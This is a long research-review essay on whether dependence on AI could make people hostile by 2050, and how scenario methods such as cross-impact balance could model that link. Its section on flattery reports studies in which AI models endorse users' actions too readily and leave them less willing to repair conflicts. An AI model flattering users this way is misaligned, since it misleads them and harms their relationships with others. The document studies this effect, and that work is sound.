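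One of Kranton's examples is the !Kung, a people of the Kalahari desert whom John Yellen described in 1990. They used to share the meat from large kills and exchange gifts over long periods. Their huts faced the centre of the village and their hearths stood outside, so everyone could see what the others were eating. After Botswana's government encouraged trade with them, they began to hoard goods instead of relying on gifts. They turned their huts away from the centre and moved their hearths indoors. According to Yellen, they wanted privacy, perhaps partly because they were ashamed of not sharing. They withdrew from one another, but nothing in Kranton's account suggests that they became enemies.

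Kranton's other main example makes mutual dependence look less attractive. In Cairo, people used personal connections to find jobs and get subsidised goods such as soap, and those who lacked the right connections went without. People in such a network need one another and have good reason to cooperate, but people outside it have a grievance. A machine that handed out soap by a fixed rule would weaken the network and might also remove the grievance.

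Markets have not wiped out favours either. Offer (1997), in *Between the gift and the market*, points out that much non-market exchange has persisted into modern times. Anyone who expects machines to end most cooperation by 2050 should explain why machines would have that effect within a few decades when markets have not had it over centuries.

### From less cooperation to hostility

If the two neighbours stop helping each other, each gets $P$, and neither has anything to gain from harming the other. The model therefore predicts withdrawal, and a scenario must add something more to explain hostility.

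Researchers who list the social risks of AI tend to stop short of claiming that it causes broader conflict. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026), a review by Google researchers, warns of weaker social skills, less patience with other people, withdrawal and weaker norms of reciprocity. It says only that AI may create the conditions for broader conflict, particularly if AI reduces empathy and tolerates abusive behaviour.

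Unequal access to machines could supply one motive for hostility. Suppose only one of the two neighbours has the machine and $\delta$ is again 0.6. The neighbour with the machine would do better if she cheated (8 against 7.5), while the other would do better if they both kept cooperating (7.5 against 6.5). He loses her help through no fault of his own and may well resent it. If they both had machines, they might drift apart without a quarrel. This suggests that hostility should grow fastest where some people have good machines and others still need their neighbours.

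People also hold back existing hostility toward those they need. A shopkeeper who loathes a customer will keep quiet if he needs the sale. If he stops needing it, he may say what he thinks, even though he dislikes the customer no more than before. A survey of feelings alone would show no change, but a count of insults or refusals to serve would. If this explanation is right, the loss of dependence should increase hostile behavior mainly among people who already dislike each other.

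Independence can also make people less hostile. An employee who can afford to leave a bullying manager doesn't have to spend years hating him, and the same goes for tenants and landlords. It isn't obvious which effect would be larger.

Dependence could also lead to hostility when machines break down. Regions that had to share a supplier's reduced capacity would find it easier if they were used to cooperating. When the machine fails, $P$ falls and people have a reason to cooperate again, so the outcome depends heavily on how quickly they resume a habit they have lost.

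### Taking turns on a single road

An experiment with small robot cars tested how such a habit is lost and whether it comes back. Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023), in *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, recruited 300 people online and put them in pairs. Each person drove a robot car by remote control along a single road toward their partner's car. A driver who left the road to let the other pass slowed by 75% and so lost part of a bonus of up to $1.50 per round. If neither gave way, they crashed and could lose the bonus altogether. Over ten rounds, a pair could do well and share the bonus fairly by taking turns giving way.

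Some pairs had cars that braked automatically, once, in front of an obstacle, and others had cars that automatically swerved off the road at the last moment. Automatic steering raises the payoff when neither driver gives way from zero to at least what a driver gets by giving way, much as the machine raises $P$ in the neighbours' game. Half the pairs in each condition could also send two fixed messages, "Go ahead." and "Thank you!" The table gives the share of rounds in which drivers were taking turns.

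| | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| Manual driving | 5.3% | 24.7% |
| Automatic braking | 7.3% | 32.0% |
| Automatic steering | 0% | 0% |
| Both systems | 5.3% | 5.3% |

With automatic steering, nobody took turns. Drivers sped up, left the swerving to the car and seldom sent messages. But among pairs without messages, automatic braking raised the share of rounds in which just one driver gave way from 34.6% to 48.6%, apparently because the slower cars gave people time to work out what the other driver intended. Shirado and colleagues conclude that it matters whether a machine supports people's decisions or replaces them.

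Payoffs can't be the whole explanation. In cars with both systems, a driver who went straight at a partner lost more time than one who gave way, so taking turns was again the best strategy. Yet people rarely took turns, even when they could send messages. Shirado and colleagues suggest that drivers with automatic steering also stop seeing the road as a problem they share.

To find out whether the effect lasts, the researchers gave 15 pairs automatic steering for five rounds and then switched it off. Drivers did not give way significantly more often in the remaining five rounds. This is some evidence that people are slow to recover the habit, but a test with 15 pairs over five rounds could easily miss a gradual recovery.

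None of this shows that the drivers became hostile. Those with automatic steering reached the goal 2.5 seconds sooner on average, and they crashed and gave way less often. After the game, people were more satisfied with partners who had given way and less satisfied with partners who had crashed into them, so automatic steering could have improved feelings in some pairs and worsened them in others.

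In *Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism*, Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues (2025) repeated the game with 240 people and compared robot cars in a real space with virtual cars on a screen. Drivers of the robot cars had fewer conflicts and took turns more, but automatic steering again reduced turn-taking and largely cancelled the benefit of the real setting. The two experiments share several authors and the same game, so a test by other researchers with a different task would be useful. The 2025 paper also warns against generalising too far from a model of this kind.

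### Flattery and cheating

Refusing to make up after a quarrel is closer to hostility than failing to take turns. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, studied how flattering AI affects people in a dispute. They first checked how common such flattery is and found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than human advisers did. When given posts from an online forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

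In one experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute of this kind and read a reply that either flattered them or told them they were wrong. In another, 800 people chatted with an AI for eight rounds about a conflict from their own lives. The researchers had set up the AI either to flatter them or not. Participants then rated themselves on scales from 1 to 7.

| | Imagined dispute | Own dispute |
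|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right, after flattery | 2.04 points higher (62%) | 1.04 points higher (25%) |
| Willingness to repair the conflict, after flattery | 1.45 points lower (28%) | 0.49 points lower (10%) |

The 10% figure is the better guide to ordinary life, because those participants had a real stake in the dispute. It corresponds to an average willingness to make up of about 4.4 out of 7 after flattery and 4.9 without it, so the flattered group was still more willing than not. Participants reported their intentions, and some may have apologised anyway. Both experiments also compared the flattering AI with one that didn't flatter. A candid AI might make people readier to apologise than they would be without any advice, in which case part of the difference would be a benefit of candour.

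Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published a version in *Science* under the same title, with three experiments and 2,405 participants. It again found that a single conversation with a flattering AI made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict.

These results are the best evidence so far that AI can keep a quarrel going, but the cause is flattery, not dependence. Asking a flattering chatbot for advice once doesn't make someone dependent on it, and a person who depends on a candid one might become a better neighbour. Participants also trusted the flattering AI more, rated its answers about 9% higher and were more willing to use it again. A company that sells a flattering chatbot could therefore increase both reliance on AI and the number of unrepaired quarrels, even if neither affected the other.

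AI could also give people better reasons to be angry. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis and colleagues (2025) gave people a chance to lie for money. According to the summary in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025), people cheated more when they delegated the decision to an AI than when they decided for themselves. They cheated most when they could give the AI a goal or choose its training data, since neither requires anyone to spell out a lie. If a landlord's software overcharges tenants because he told it to "maximise income", the tenants have a real grievance, even if he never thought he was cheating them.

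Leib and colleagues then tested whether people punish selfishness differently when an AI recommended it. Evaluators could give up some of their own money to punish people who had actually behaved selfishly. They were more lenient toward those who had followed selfish advice, but whether the advice came from an AI or a human made no difference. This suggests that people react mainly to what someone did and what advice they received. The evaluators were not the victims, though, and victims might be less forgiving.

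Handing a decision to a machine doesn't always make people more selfish. People who program a self-driving car in advance cooperate more than people who drive themselves, apparently because the short-term reward for selfishness is less tempting when they plan ahead.

### Machines that improve relations

In *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* (Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues, 2023), pairs of people chatted with or without replies suggested by AI. The suggestions made conversations faster and more positive, and partners felt closer and thought each other more cooperative. But people who suspected a partner of using suggested replies judged that partner more harshly. By 2050 people may suspect everyone of using them, so the benefit might not last.

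AI can also help groups that disagree. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) had small groups of people in Britain discuss divisive political questions. An AI system drafted statements that each group might accept and revised them after criticism. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators, and the groups were less divided afterwards.

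In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked more than 2,000 people who believed a conspiracy theory to discuss it with an AI that argued against it. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months, much longer than the other experiments ran. This matters for a scenario in which conspiracy stories divide people into camps. Someone who stops believing that a group is plotting against him has less reason to hate it, though the experiment didn't focus on hatred.

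| Experiment | What the machine did | Measure closest to hostility | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shirado and colleagues | Steered around the other car | Satisfaction with the partner | Unclear |
| Cheng and colleagues | Flattered a user about a dispute | Willingness to repair it | Worse |
| Köbis and colleagues | Acted for someone who could gain by lying | Dishonesty | Worse |
| Hohenstein and colleagues | Suggested replies | Closeness and perceived cooperation | Better, unless the partner suspected it |
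| Tessler and colleagues | Drafted statements for a group | Division within the group | Better |
| Costello and colleagues | Argued against a conspiracy theory | Belief in the theory | Better |

The direction of the effect depends on what the machine does, which makes it hard to blame dependence in general. None of these experiments varied how much people would lose if they had to do without the machine. A researcher could fill part of this gap cheaply with the robot cars. All drivers would use the same automatic steering, but some would practise manual driving beforehand so that they depended on it less. The automatic steering would then fail, and each driver could pay to reduce their partner's bonus. If unpractised drivers paid more to hurt their partners, that would be direct evidence of a link between dependence and hostility, at least in a game.

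### Conflict first, or a cause of both

Outside the laboratory, people who rely heavily on machines could be more hostile even if machines had no effect on anyone's relationships.

In a hypothetical town of 1,000 adults, 200 have fallen out with their families. Half of those 200 then start using an AI companion, as do 10% of the other 800. Of the town's 180 users, 100 (56%) have fallen out with their families, compared with 12% of the 820 non-users. Users are more than four times as likely to have fallen out with their families, even though every conflict began before the person started using a companion.

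Something similar could partly explain why researchers have found heavy emotional reliance on chatbots. Organisations may behave the same way, since a company whose managers and staff distrust each other has more reason to buy software that monitors work.

Falling out with people can also increase machine dependence directly, because friends and neighbours are a fallback when machines fail. A woman whose sister would drive her to hospital loses little when automated taxis stop running, but she loses much more if the two are no longer speaking.

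A third factor, such as job losses, could also cause both dependence and hostility. Evidence from Cheng and colleagues suggests that flattering AI could too. Researchers could control for income or unemployment in a survey, but this would remove only the influences they had thought to measure.

Surveys that follow the same people for years would show whether dependence or hostility rose first, but they wouldn't establish that one caused the other. A person may turn to machines because they expect a divorce or a job loss, which the survey records only later and which could itself make them hostile.

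### A study that could settle the link

A convincing study would vary dependence on AI without varying its use. A government could introduce the same AI systems for hospitals, payments and food distribution in many towns, then randomly divide the towns into two groups. One group would keep a fallback, with trained staff and regular days of working without AI, while the other would keep none, as many organisations would choose to do anyway. Because the extra jobs in the fallback towns might themselves make people friendlier, the government would spend the same amount in the other towns on unrelated jobs, such as looking after parks. A third group of towns could get the AI systems several years later, to show the systems' overall effect.

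Researchers would run drills to check that the groups differ in how much output they lose without AI. To measure hostility, they would ask the two questions in the claim, about trust and about coldness toward other groups. They could also offer residents a small sum and let them give up part of it to take money from a stranger in another group. They would measure withdrawal separately, by asking how often people see friends.

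In *Interactive AI and Human Behavior*, Pi, Turkay and Bogiatzis-Gibbons (2025) draw on a workshop with 13 specialists to argue that surveys, interviews and randomised trials often fail to capture how people's relationships with AI change over time. They recommend combining long-term studies with close observation of daily life. In the trial, researchers could live in a few of the towns and watch how people deal with a failed payment system, which might reveal a mechanism the questionnaire did not cover.

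The size of the trial depends on the size of the effect. A third of the 15-point rise in the claim is 5 points. If 20% of adults are hostile in towns with a fallback and 25% in towns without one, the number of people needed in each group is about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[0.20 \times 0.80 + 0.25 \times 0.75]}{(0.25-0.20)^2} \approx 1{,}090.$$

The values 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is no difference and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. People in the same town tend to resemble one another, so each extra interview there adds less information. With 50 interviews per town and a modest correlation of 0.02 within towns, the researchers would need about twice as many people, or roughly 44 towns in each group.

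They would also have to wait 22 years, from a baseline in 2028 to 2050, for the full 5-point difference to appear. If the difference grows evenly, they would have to detect a smaller one in a shorter trial.

| Length of trial | Expected difference | Towns needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1.1 points | about 790 |
| 10 years | 2.3 points | about 200 |
| 15 years | 3.4 points | about 90 |
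| 22 years | 5 points | about 44 |

A five-year trial would therefore be far too large for most countries, but one lasting 10 to 15 years might be feasible. Interviewing the same people each time would further reduce the sample needed. A government that started in 2028 could have a useful answer by about 2040, early enough to restore fallbacks if dependence did turn out to cause hostility.

If towns without a fallback became more hostile than towns with one, dependence would be a cause. If both groups became equally hostile, and more so than the towns still waiting for AI, the AI systems would be doing harm in some other way, perhaps through lost jobs or flattery. If people only saw less of their friends, the effect would be withdrawal rather than hostility.

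Even a trial on this scale would miss hostility that spreads through national politics, because residents of all the towns vote in the same elections and see much of the same news. If a politician blamed migrants for a hospital failure in one town, people in the others would hear it too. To estimate that part of the effect, researchers would have to compare countries, which differ in many other ways and cannot be randomly assigned to groups.

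## Combining the factors into consistent scenarios

A trial that could settle the link would not produce results until about 2040, so anyone writing a 2050 scenario before then has to combine the factors by judgement. Dependence may be easy or hard to reverse, a few people or nearly everyone may gain from the machines, and people may get on well or badly. Only some of these combinations are consistent.

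Three factors with two versions each give eight combinations, which one person could think through in an evening, but fifteen factors with three versions each give more than 14 million. Scenario builders have several methods for reducing the number of combinations. These differ mainly in how many judgements they require and whether they can represent one factor influencing another.

### Two axes and four stories

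In the quickest method, a group lists the forces that could shape its subject, picks the two that seem most important and most uncertain, and draws them as crossing axes. The group then writes a story for each of the four quadrants. *The Current state of scenario development* (2007) traces this technique to the oil company Shell and the consultancy Global Business Network. It calls the technique excellent but describes its dominance as unfortunate, because most practitioners don't know that more than two dozen others exist.

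UNDP, the United Nations development agency, illustrates the method with axes close to the ones needed here: the pace of technology adoption (fast or slow) and social cohesion (high or low). It describes the corner with fast adoption and low cohesion as a "fragmented world of tech elites and marginalized communities". This resembles the scenario of dependence and hostility, but it adds elites, which neither axis implies. A society could adopt technology quickly and divide over religion, for example. With elites added, a reader can't tell whether the hostility comes from the technology or from who owns it.

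A two-axis grid requires a scenario for every combination of factors, however unlikely. If the axes are dependence and hostility, the group will write about all four combinations whether or not one factor causes the other, so the exercise can't test the link between them.

Having only two axes also makes some combinations of trends hard to place. For Arup's *2050 Scenarios* (2019), a working group at the engineering firm took 20 factors and clustered their possible trajectories along two axes, planetary health and societal condition. The second axis covers quality of life, public health, governance, education and work. A society whose people become healthier and better educated while growing to hate each other has no obvious place on it. Schultz, Crews and Lum (2012), in *Scenarios*, report the criticism that the method produces a "flatland" of futures, in which people don't examine their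 present worldviews closely enough.

The axes may not give a group a shared picture. Researchers watched professional futurists at work for *practicing the scenario axes technique* (2006) and found them using the axes in three different ways: as a backbone, as a building scaffold and as a foundation. *Re-thinking the 2X2 scenario method* finds that planners from the same school interpret the method in two ways, each with its own drawbacks.

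The method's main advantage is that it is quick. Arup had a first version after a two-day session. Futuribles' *Scenario Building* recommends the technique for checking that a policy holds up in a range of conditions, and a health ministry could use it in a day to test its staffing plan against four different futures. The method is not suited to working out whether dependence makes people hostile.

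### Listing the states and striking out pairs

Morphological analysis keeps more of the factors. The builder lists the possible states of each factor, checks every pair of states, and discards any combination that contains a pair that cannot coexist.

Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu (2024), in *Projections of Earth's technosphere*, used this method to imagine Earth a thousand years from now. They wanted examples of what astronomers might look for on other planets, since a distant civilisation's technology could leave traces that a telescope can detect. They began with three factors for society:

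- The economy has scarce resources or plentiful ones.
- One actor, a few, everyone or no one holds political power.
- Society is hierarchical or distributed.

The three factors have two, four and two possible states, which gives 16 combinations and 20 pairs of states from different factors. The researchers scored each pair from 0 (not consistent) to 3 (highly consistent) and kept those that scored 2 or 3. This excluded eight pairs, such as rule by one actor in a distributed society, and left only three of the 16 combinations.

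Five factors for technology, such as how far it overlaps with the living world and whether anyone plans its development, gave another 360 combinations. This time the researchers kept only pairs with a score of 3, which left 11 combinations. The full process went as follows:

| Stage | Combinations left |
|---|---|
| All combinations of society and technology (16 × 360) | 5,760 |
| After striking out pairs within each set (3 × 11) | 33 |
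| After judging whether each society fits each technology | 16 |
| After grouping similar technologies | 10 |

The final ten scenarios are 0.17% of the original number, and they reflect several of the researchers' choices as well as logic. One choice was the stricter cut-off for technology. Haqq-Misra and colleagues had noted that a smaller set would make the later analysis less burdensome. At the third stage, they compared the "myth" they had assigned to each society with the myth of each technology. They rejected the combination of a single ruler with planetary engineering, though it is easy to imagine a dictator undertaking such a project.

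One early result matters more for scenarios of dependence. In all three surviving societies, plentiful resources go with widely spread power and social structures, and scarce resources go with rule by one or a few. This excludes a world where machines produce plenty and a few people control it, roughly the America of *Manna*, before any scenario is written. That exclusion may be justified over a thousand years, but for 2050 it would remove one of the futures that people most need to examine.

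None of the eight factors describes how people get on with each other. The researchers add conflict later, when they turn the combinations into stories. In "Out of Eden", for example, opponents of technology restore Earth to a pristine state while its supporters spread through space. The consistency check did not cover this split.

Haqq-Misra and colleagues used the language model Claude at several points. When they checked pairs for consistency, Claude described each pair and gave brief arguments for and against it. They say this saved significant time but produced some wrong assessments, so they reviewed every pair and made the decisions themselves. Claude also described the combinations that survived within each set. These descriptions suggested that some technologies were similar enough to group, and the researchers grouped them by hand. Claude then described the possible pairings of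 society and technology, but the researchers judged which ones fitted. Finally, it drafted an account of about 300 to 500 words for each of the ten scenarios. If a draft broke one of the assumptions, the researchers prompted Claude again until it no longer did. They then edited the text and added events to connect it to the present. They accept that other people following the same steps might describe different worlds.

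Morphological analysis is worth a few weeks' work when the builder fears missing a possibility and can say fairly confidently which conditions are incompatible. It is poorly suited to tendencies, because the builder must either keep or strike out each pair of conditions. It also doesn't show whether one condition causes the other. Keeping the pair "hard-to-reverse dependence" and "hostile relations" means only that they can occur together. If the builder strikes out "hard-to-reverse dependence" and "cooperative relations", the analysis assumes that such dependence rules out cooperation, which is the claim the scenario was supposed to examine.

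### Cross-impact balance

Cross-impact balance replaces the yes or no with a score, usually from −3 to +3, for how strongly each state promotes or restricts each state of the other factors. Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle of the University of Stuttgart developed it in 2001. It builds on a method that Gordon and Hayward introduced in 1968. Critics of that earlier method said expert judgements are too soft a base for complex calculations. Weimer-Jehle (2009) answers them in *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* with a method that requires little more than addition.

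An invented example shows the whole calculation. It has three factors:

- **A, dependence on machines:** hard to reverse (A1) or reversible (A2).
- **B, gains from machines:** narrow (B1) or shared (B2).
- **C, relations between people:** hostile (C1) or cooperative (C2).

Each row of the next table gives the push from one state.

| If this is the case | Push toward A1 | Push toward B1 | Push toward C1 |
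|---|---|---|---|
| A1, dependence hard to reverse | | +1 | +1 |
| A2, dependence reversible | | −1 | 0 |
| B1, narrow gains | +1 | | +2 |
| B2, shared gains | 0 | | −2 |
| C1, hostile relations | +1 | +1 | |
| C2, cooperative relations | 0 | −1 | |

The opposite state always gets the opposite score, so +2 toward hostility is also −2 toward cooperation. Each score is based on an argument. Dependence that is hard to reverse pushes toward narrow gains because a supplier can charge more when its customers can't leave. Hostile relations push toward dependence because people who have fallen out with their neighbours can no longer turn to them for help. The +1 from A1 toward C1 represents the disputed direct effect of dependence on hostility.

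A combination is consistent if every factor is in the state that the other factors push it toward most strongly. If $z_i$ is the state of factor $i$, and $C_{ij}(z_i, l)$ is its push on state $l$ of factor $j$, then for every factor $j$ and every state $l$

$$\sum_{i \neq j} C_{ij}(z_i, z_j) \ge \sum_{i \neq j} C_{ij}(z_i, l).$$

In this example, the rule requires a total push of zero or more for each of A1, B1 and C1, and zero or less for each of A2, B2 and C2. A total of zero is a tie, which the rule counts as consistent.

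Take A1-B2-C2, in which dependence is hard to reverse, gains are shared and relations are cooperative. Dependence pushes toward hostility by +1 and shared gains by −2, which makes −1, so relations stay cooperative. The push toward narrow gains is +1 from dependence and −1 from cooperation, a tie. Neither shared gains nor cooperation pushes on dependence at all, so that is a tie too. The combination survives. The same sums for all eight give:

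| Combination | Toward A1 | Toward B1 | Toward C1 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A1-B1-C1** | +2 | +2 | +3 | **Consistent** |
| A1-B1-C2 | +1 | 0 | +3 | Relations would turn hostile |
| A1-B2-C1 | +1 | +2 | −1 | Gains would narrow, relations would improve |
| **A1-B2-C2** | 0 | 0 | −1 | **Consistent, with two ties** |
| A2-B1-C1 | +2 | 0 | +2 | Dependence would become hard to reverse |
| A2-B1-C2 | +1 | −2 | +2 | All three would change |
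| A2-B2-C1 | +1 | 0 | −2 | Dependence would become hard to reverse, relations would improve |
| **A2-B2-C2** | 0 | −2 | −2 | **Consistent, with one tie** |

Hard-to-reverse dependence is therefore consistent with both hostility and cooperation. Which one occurs depends on how the gains are divided, since in every remaining scenario narrow gains go with hostility and shared gains go with cooperation.

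### What the disputed score does

If the disputed score rises from +1 to +3, the push toward hostility in A1-B2-C2 becomes +3 − 2 = +1, so people can no longer stay cooperative and the combination drops out. This leaves only A1-B1-C1 and A2-B2-C2, so dependence that is hard to reverse now always comes with hostility. A reader who saw only this result might take it as support for the claim about 2050, but it follows from one number the builder entered.

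Raising the score from +1 to +3 implies that dependence harms relations more than sharing the gains improves them, because shared gains push away from hostility by 2. An expert can argue about that claim more easily than about a bare number. The experiments on AI and social behaviour found effects in both directions, and none of them varied dependence itself, so a score near zero is easier to defend than +3.

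The same three combinations remain consistent at every whole-number score from −1 to +2. At zero, where dependence has no direct effect on hostility, the dependent and hostile future is still consistent, and hostility still occurs only alongside dependence. The hostile future remains consistent even if A1 also has no effect on the gains, because narrow gains and hostility then sustain each other and both make dependence harder to reverse.

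In Weimer-Jehle's own example, five acquaintances each agree, disagree or have no opinion on a public question, which gives 243 combinations. Only two of these are consistent with how the acquaintances influence one another. Tom and Ray, two of the acquaintances, share an opinion in both combinations, although neither directly influences the other. Finding dependence and hostility together in a consistent scenario is therefore not evidence that one causes the other.

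The ties matter as much as the disputed score. Weimer-Jehle calls a consistent combination with a tie "marginal", and both peaceful futures are marginal. If ties counted as failures, only A1-B1-C1 would be consistent, and hostility would seem unavoidable from the same scores. The ties on dependence arise because shared gains and cooperation both have a push of 0 toward A1. If people who get on well rely on machines more comfortably and let their fallbacks go, C2 would push toward A1 by +1. A2-B2-C2 would then become inconsistent, leaving deep dependence in the only peaceful future. If instead shared gains push the other way by the same amount, because people can afford to keep fallbacks, A1-B2-C2 would become inconsistent.

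A standard check is to add random shocks to all the scores many times and count how often each combination stays consistent. With normally distributed shocks with a standard deviation of 0.3, A1-B1-C1 stays consistent almost every time, A2-B2-C2 about half the time and A1-B2-C2 about a quarter of the time. These figures measure how robust each result is to changes in the scores. The likelihood of each future needs a separate estimate.

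### Missing factors

Three factors are too few for a serious scenario. Suppose the builder adds a tax that spreads the gains from machines, and gives it a push of −3 toward narrow gains (B1). With the tax in place, the total push toward B1 in the hostile future (A1-B1-C1) falls from +2 to −1, so that future drops out and only the two peaceful ones remain. But people who have already captured the gains may be able to block the tax. If the builder also adds a push from narrow gains against the tax, the hostile future returns in a version without it. These additions change the conclusion twice without altering any of the original scores.

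More factors mean far more judgements. The three-factor example needs 12 numbers. With 15 factors of three states each, there are 210 ordered pairs of factors, and each pair needs nine scores, or 1,890 in all. Morphological analysis would need half as many, because it ignores direction. Scoring all 1,890 at a minute each would take a group more than 31 hours, and a minute isn't long for a question such as whether shared gains make people friendlier.

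Cross-impact balance analysis began at ZIRIUS's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis Lab* in Stuttgart, which recommends it for subjects that people understand only in words and that are too complex to work out in their heads. Dependence and hostility fit that description, so the method is worth the effort here. A sensible compromise is to use six to ten factors, after dropping any that don't influence the others.

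### Who sets the scores

According to Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)*, the scores can come from published research, consultation with experts or experienced estimation. In practice, many come from a small group meeting in person. Ross and Ross (2026), in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, list problems with these meetings: organisers pick the experts by hand, a majority or a forceful individual can settle the outcome, and records seldom mention who disagreed.

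Averaging the experts' scores does not resolve their disagreement. Suppose two experts score the disputed link at 0 and two score it at +3. The average is 1.5, so A1-B2-C2 survives, and the published scenarios show that a dependent society can be cooperative even though half of the panel thinks it can't. It would be more honest to run the calculation once with each score and publish both sets of scenarios.

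The choice of experts can also decide the result. A panel of engineers who worry about outages may give dependence high scores on everything, while a panel of labour economists may score the division of gains highest. The builder should at least ask someone who doubts a link to score it, and should write down the reason for each number that changes which scenarios survive. In the example above, only the disputed score and the pushes behind the ties need reasons.

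### Language models as experts and authors

Ross and Ross avoided the cost of human experts by having one language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, play five experts on Germany's energy transition to 2050. The simulated experts chose 15 factors with three states each, debated them and filled in the whole matrix, rating their confidence in each score from 1 to 5. A program then drew scores at random around the agreed values, with a wider spread where confidence was low and for later years, and ran the system forward 10,000 times.

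The speed lets builders repeat the exercise with different questions or a different panel. The workshop transcripts, more than 250,000 words long, also let readers look up the reasoning behind a score, which few human panels allow. But all five experts came from the same model, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among five people with separate careers. Ross and Ross mention that a different model could play each expert, but this would probably help little because the models have learned from much the same text.

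Instructions can also shape the outcome. A second simulated panel, which chose one path for detailed modelling, was instructed to prefer paths that reach net-zero emissions by 2050 unless it could justify an exception, and it chose one that does. That is reasonable if the aim is to plan for net zero, but the choice is not evidence that Germany will or won't get there. Prompting for scenarios in which machines drive people apart will produce them just as reliably.

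Tests of simulated experts have had mixed results. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) compared them with human specialists who had estimated how likely an attacker is to develop working malware with help from AI systems of different ability. In the largest disagreement, the models put the chance at 51–61% and the humans at 30–39%. The humans had warned that this case looked harder on paper than it was, which may explain part of the gap. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, calls it promising that some simulated estimates correlate highly with those of human experts. It also cites findings that models favour well-documented settings, differ from one another and are difficult to validate where nobody knows the right answer. *Linear-LLM-SCM* (2026), which tested whether models can estimate the sizes of causal effects, warns against using them for this in real healthcare decisions.

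The score for the disputed link estimates the size of a causal effect, which nobody knows. Even a model that matched human experts perfectly would only reproduce their uncertainty, or hide it behind a number that looks certain. This subject also poses a particular risk, because language models learn from many stories in which machines make people helpless or cruel. A model may give the link a high score because the idea is common in fiction.

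Computers can also go wrong at the earlier step of choosing factors. Costa and Aparicio (2025), in *Exploring the Societal and Economic Impacts of Artificial Intelligence*, used an older statistical technique that groups words that tend to occur together in research abstracts, and it produced six topics, including "Molecular Medicine and Oncology". From these they chose digital education, renewable energy and financial markets as the critical dimensions for AI's effects on society. The technique finds what researchers write about, so it could miss a factor such as trust between neighbours, which may matter enormously but appear in few abstracts.

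Models are safer as critics and drafters, because a person can check the work. A builder might ask one for the best argument against each score, or for factors the panel has overlooked, and then decide what to change. Pérez-Ortiz (2024) argues similarly in *From Prediction to Foresight* that AI should support human judgement in foresight without replacing it. Drafts need checking for contradictions as well as factual errors. In *Polyscene*, Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi (2026) cite research in which stories by language models read smoothly but were often inconsistent. Ross and Ross warn that even a consistent set of states may not make a coherent story, because each state may fit the scores while the whole remains hard to explain.

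### An end state without a history

Abdelwahed and colleagues also point out that morphological analysis and cross-impact balance give an end state but not the events that lead to it. With their own program, Polyscene, a person writes down which events are possible and what each one requires and changes, and the program finds every outcome that a limited number of events can reach. Starting from relations among six countries on 1 January 2021, and allowing at most five events, it produced eight scenarios. Three wars broke out among those countries in the next five years, and each was the end of one of the scenarios. The result is encouraging, though the researchers published it in 2026 and could have known about the wars when they wrote the rules.

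The invented example shows why the order of events matters. Suppose a society starts at A2-B1-C2, where dependence is still reversible, gains are narrow and people get along. All three factors are under pressure to change. If the gains become shared first, the society reaches A2-B2-C2 and stays there. If relations turn hostile first, dependence then becomes hard to reverse and the society ends at A1-B1-C1. It also ends there if dependence becomes hard to reverse first, because the narrow gains then turn people against each other. The scores are the same in all three cases and don't determine which change comes first.

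## Writing the path to 2050

If the order of events can separate a peaceful society from a hostile one, a scenario needs a route as well as an end state. One way to find a route is backcasting, which starts from the future, as Blog of the APA's *Backcasting* (2026) explains. The writer asks what had to be true some years before the end state, then some years before that, and so on back to the present. A forecaster instead extends today's trends forward. *Futures under glass* (Robinson, 1990) proposed backcasting for changes 20 to 100 years ahead.

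Most people who use the method start from a future they want. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) describes a workshop where participants pictured the world they would like to live in ten years from now, including AI that strengthens ties between people. They then worked backward to the kinds of governance that could produce that world.

This method also works for unwanted futures. *Threatcasting* (Vanatta and Johnson, 2018) describes a version for military planners. Small groups invent a threat ten years ahead and mark two kinds of points on the way to it. Gates are actions the defenders could take to prevent or soften the threat. Flags are events beyond their control that have lasting consequences. At a 2017 workshop, one group imagined a small state using an American team's AI to direct an army of robots. One of its gates was for countries to keep spare capacity in critical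 systems, which is close to the idea of a fallback.

New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC) advises first mapping the range of possible futures in a separate exercise, so that the chosen future isn't just an extension of the present. The consistent combinations of dependence, gains and relations can serve as that map.

### Backwards from the hostile outcome

Some of the conditions for earlier years follow from the wording of the claim about 2050. Hostility has to rise by at least 15 percentage points from a baseline in 2028 or earlier. If it rises evenly from 2028, it is up by about 1 point in 2030, 5 in 2035 and 8 in 2040. If it hasn't risen by 2040, it has to rise by an average of 1.5 points a year over the last decade.

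Long careers also slow the growth of dependence. If careers again last 40 years and ages are evenly spread, half of the radiologists working in 2050 will have learned to read scans unaided even if medical schools stop teaching this in 2030. If the schools stop in 2040, three-quarters will have learned it. Retirement alone is therefore too slow to remove the fallback by 2050, so a path to severe dependence needs hospitals to cut staff or to expand their services far beyond what people could do by hand.

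The rest of the path takes more guesswork. This is one version:

| Year | What is true by then | Choice that could still turn the path |
|---|---|---|
| 2050 | Hospitals, payments and food distribution stay crippled for months without AI. Hostility is up by 15 points. | Too late for this date |
| 2040 | Hospitals have no trained reserve and no second supplier. People blame one another for lost work and for breakdowns. | Governments pay to train a reserve and agree in advance how regions will share scarce capacity. |
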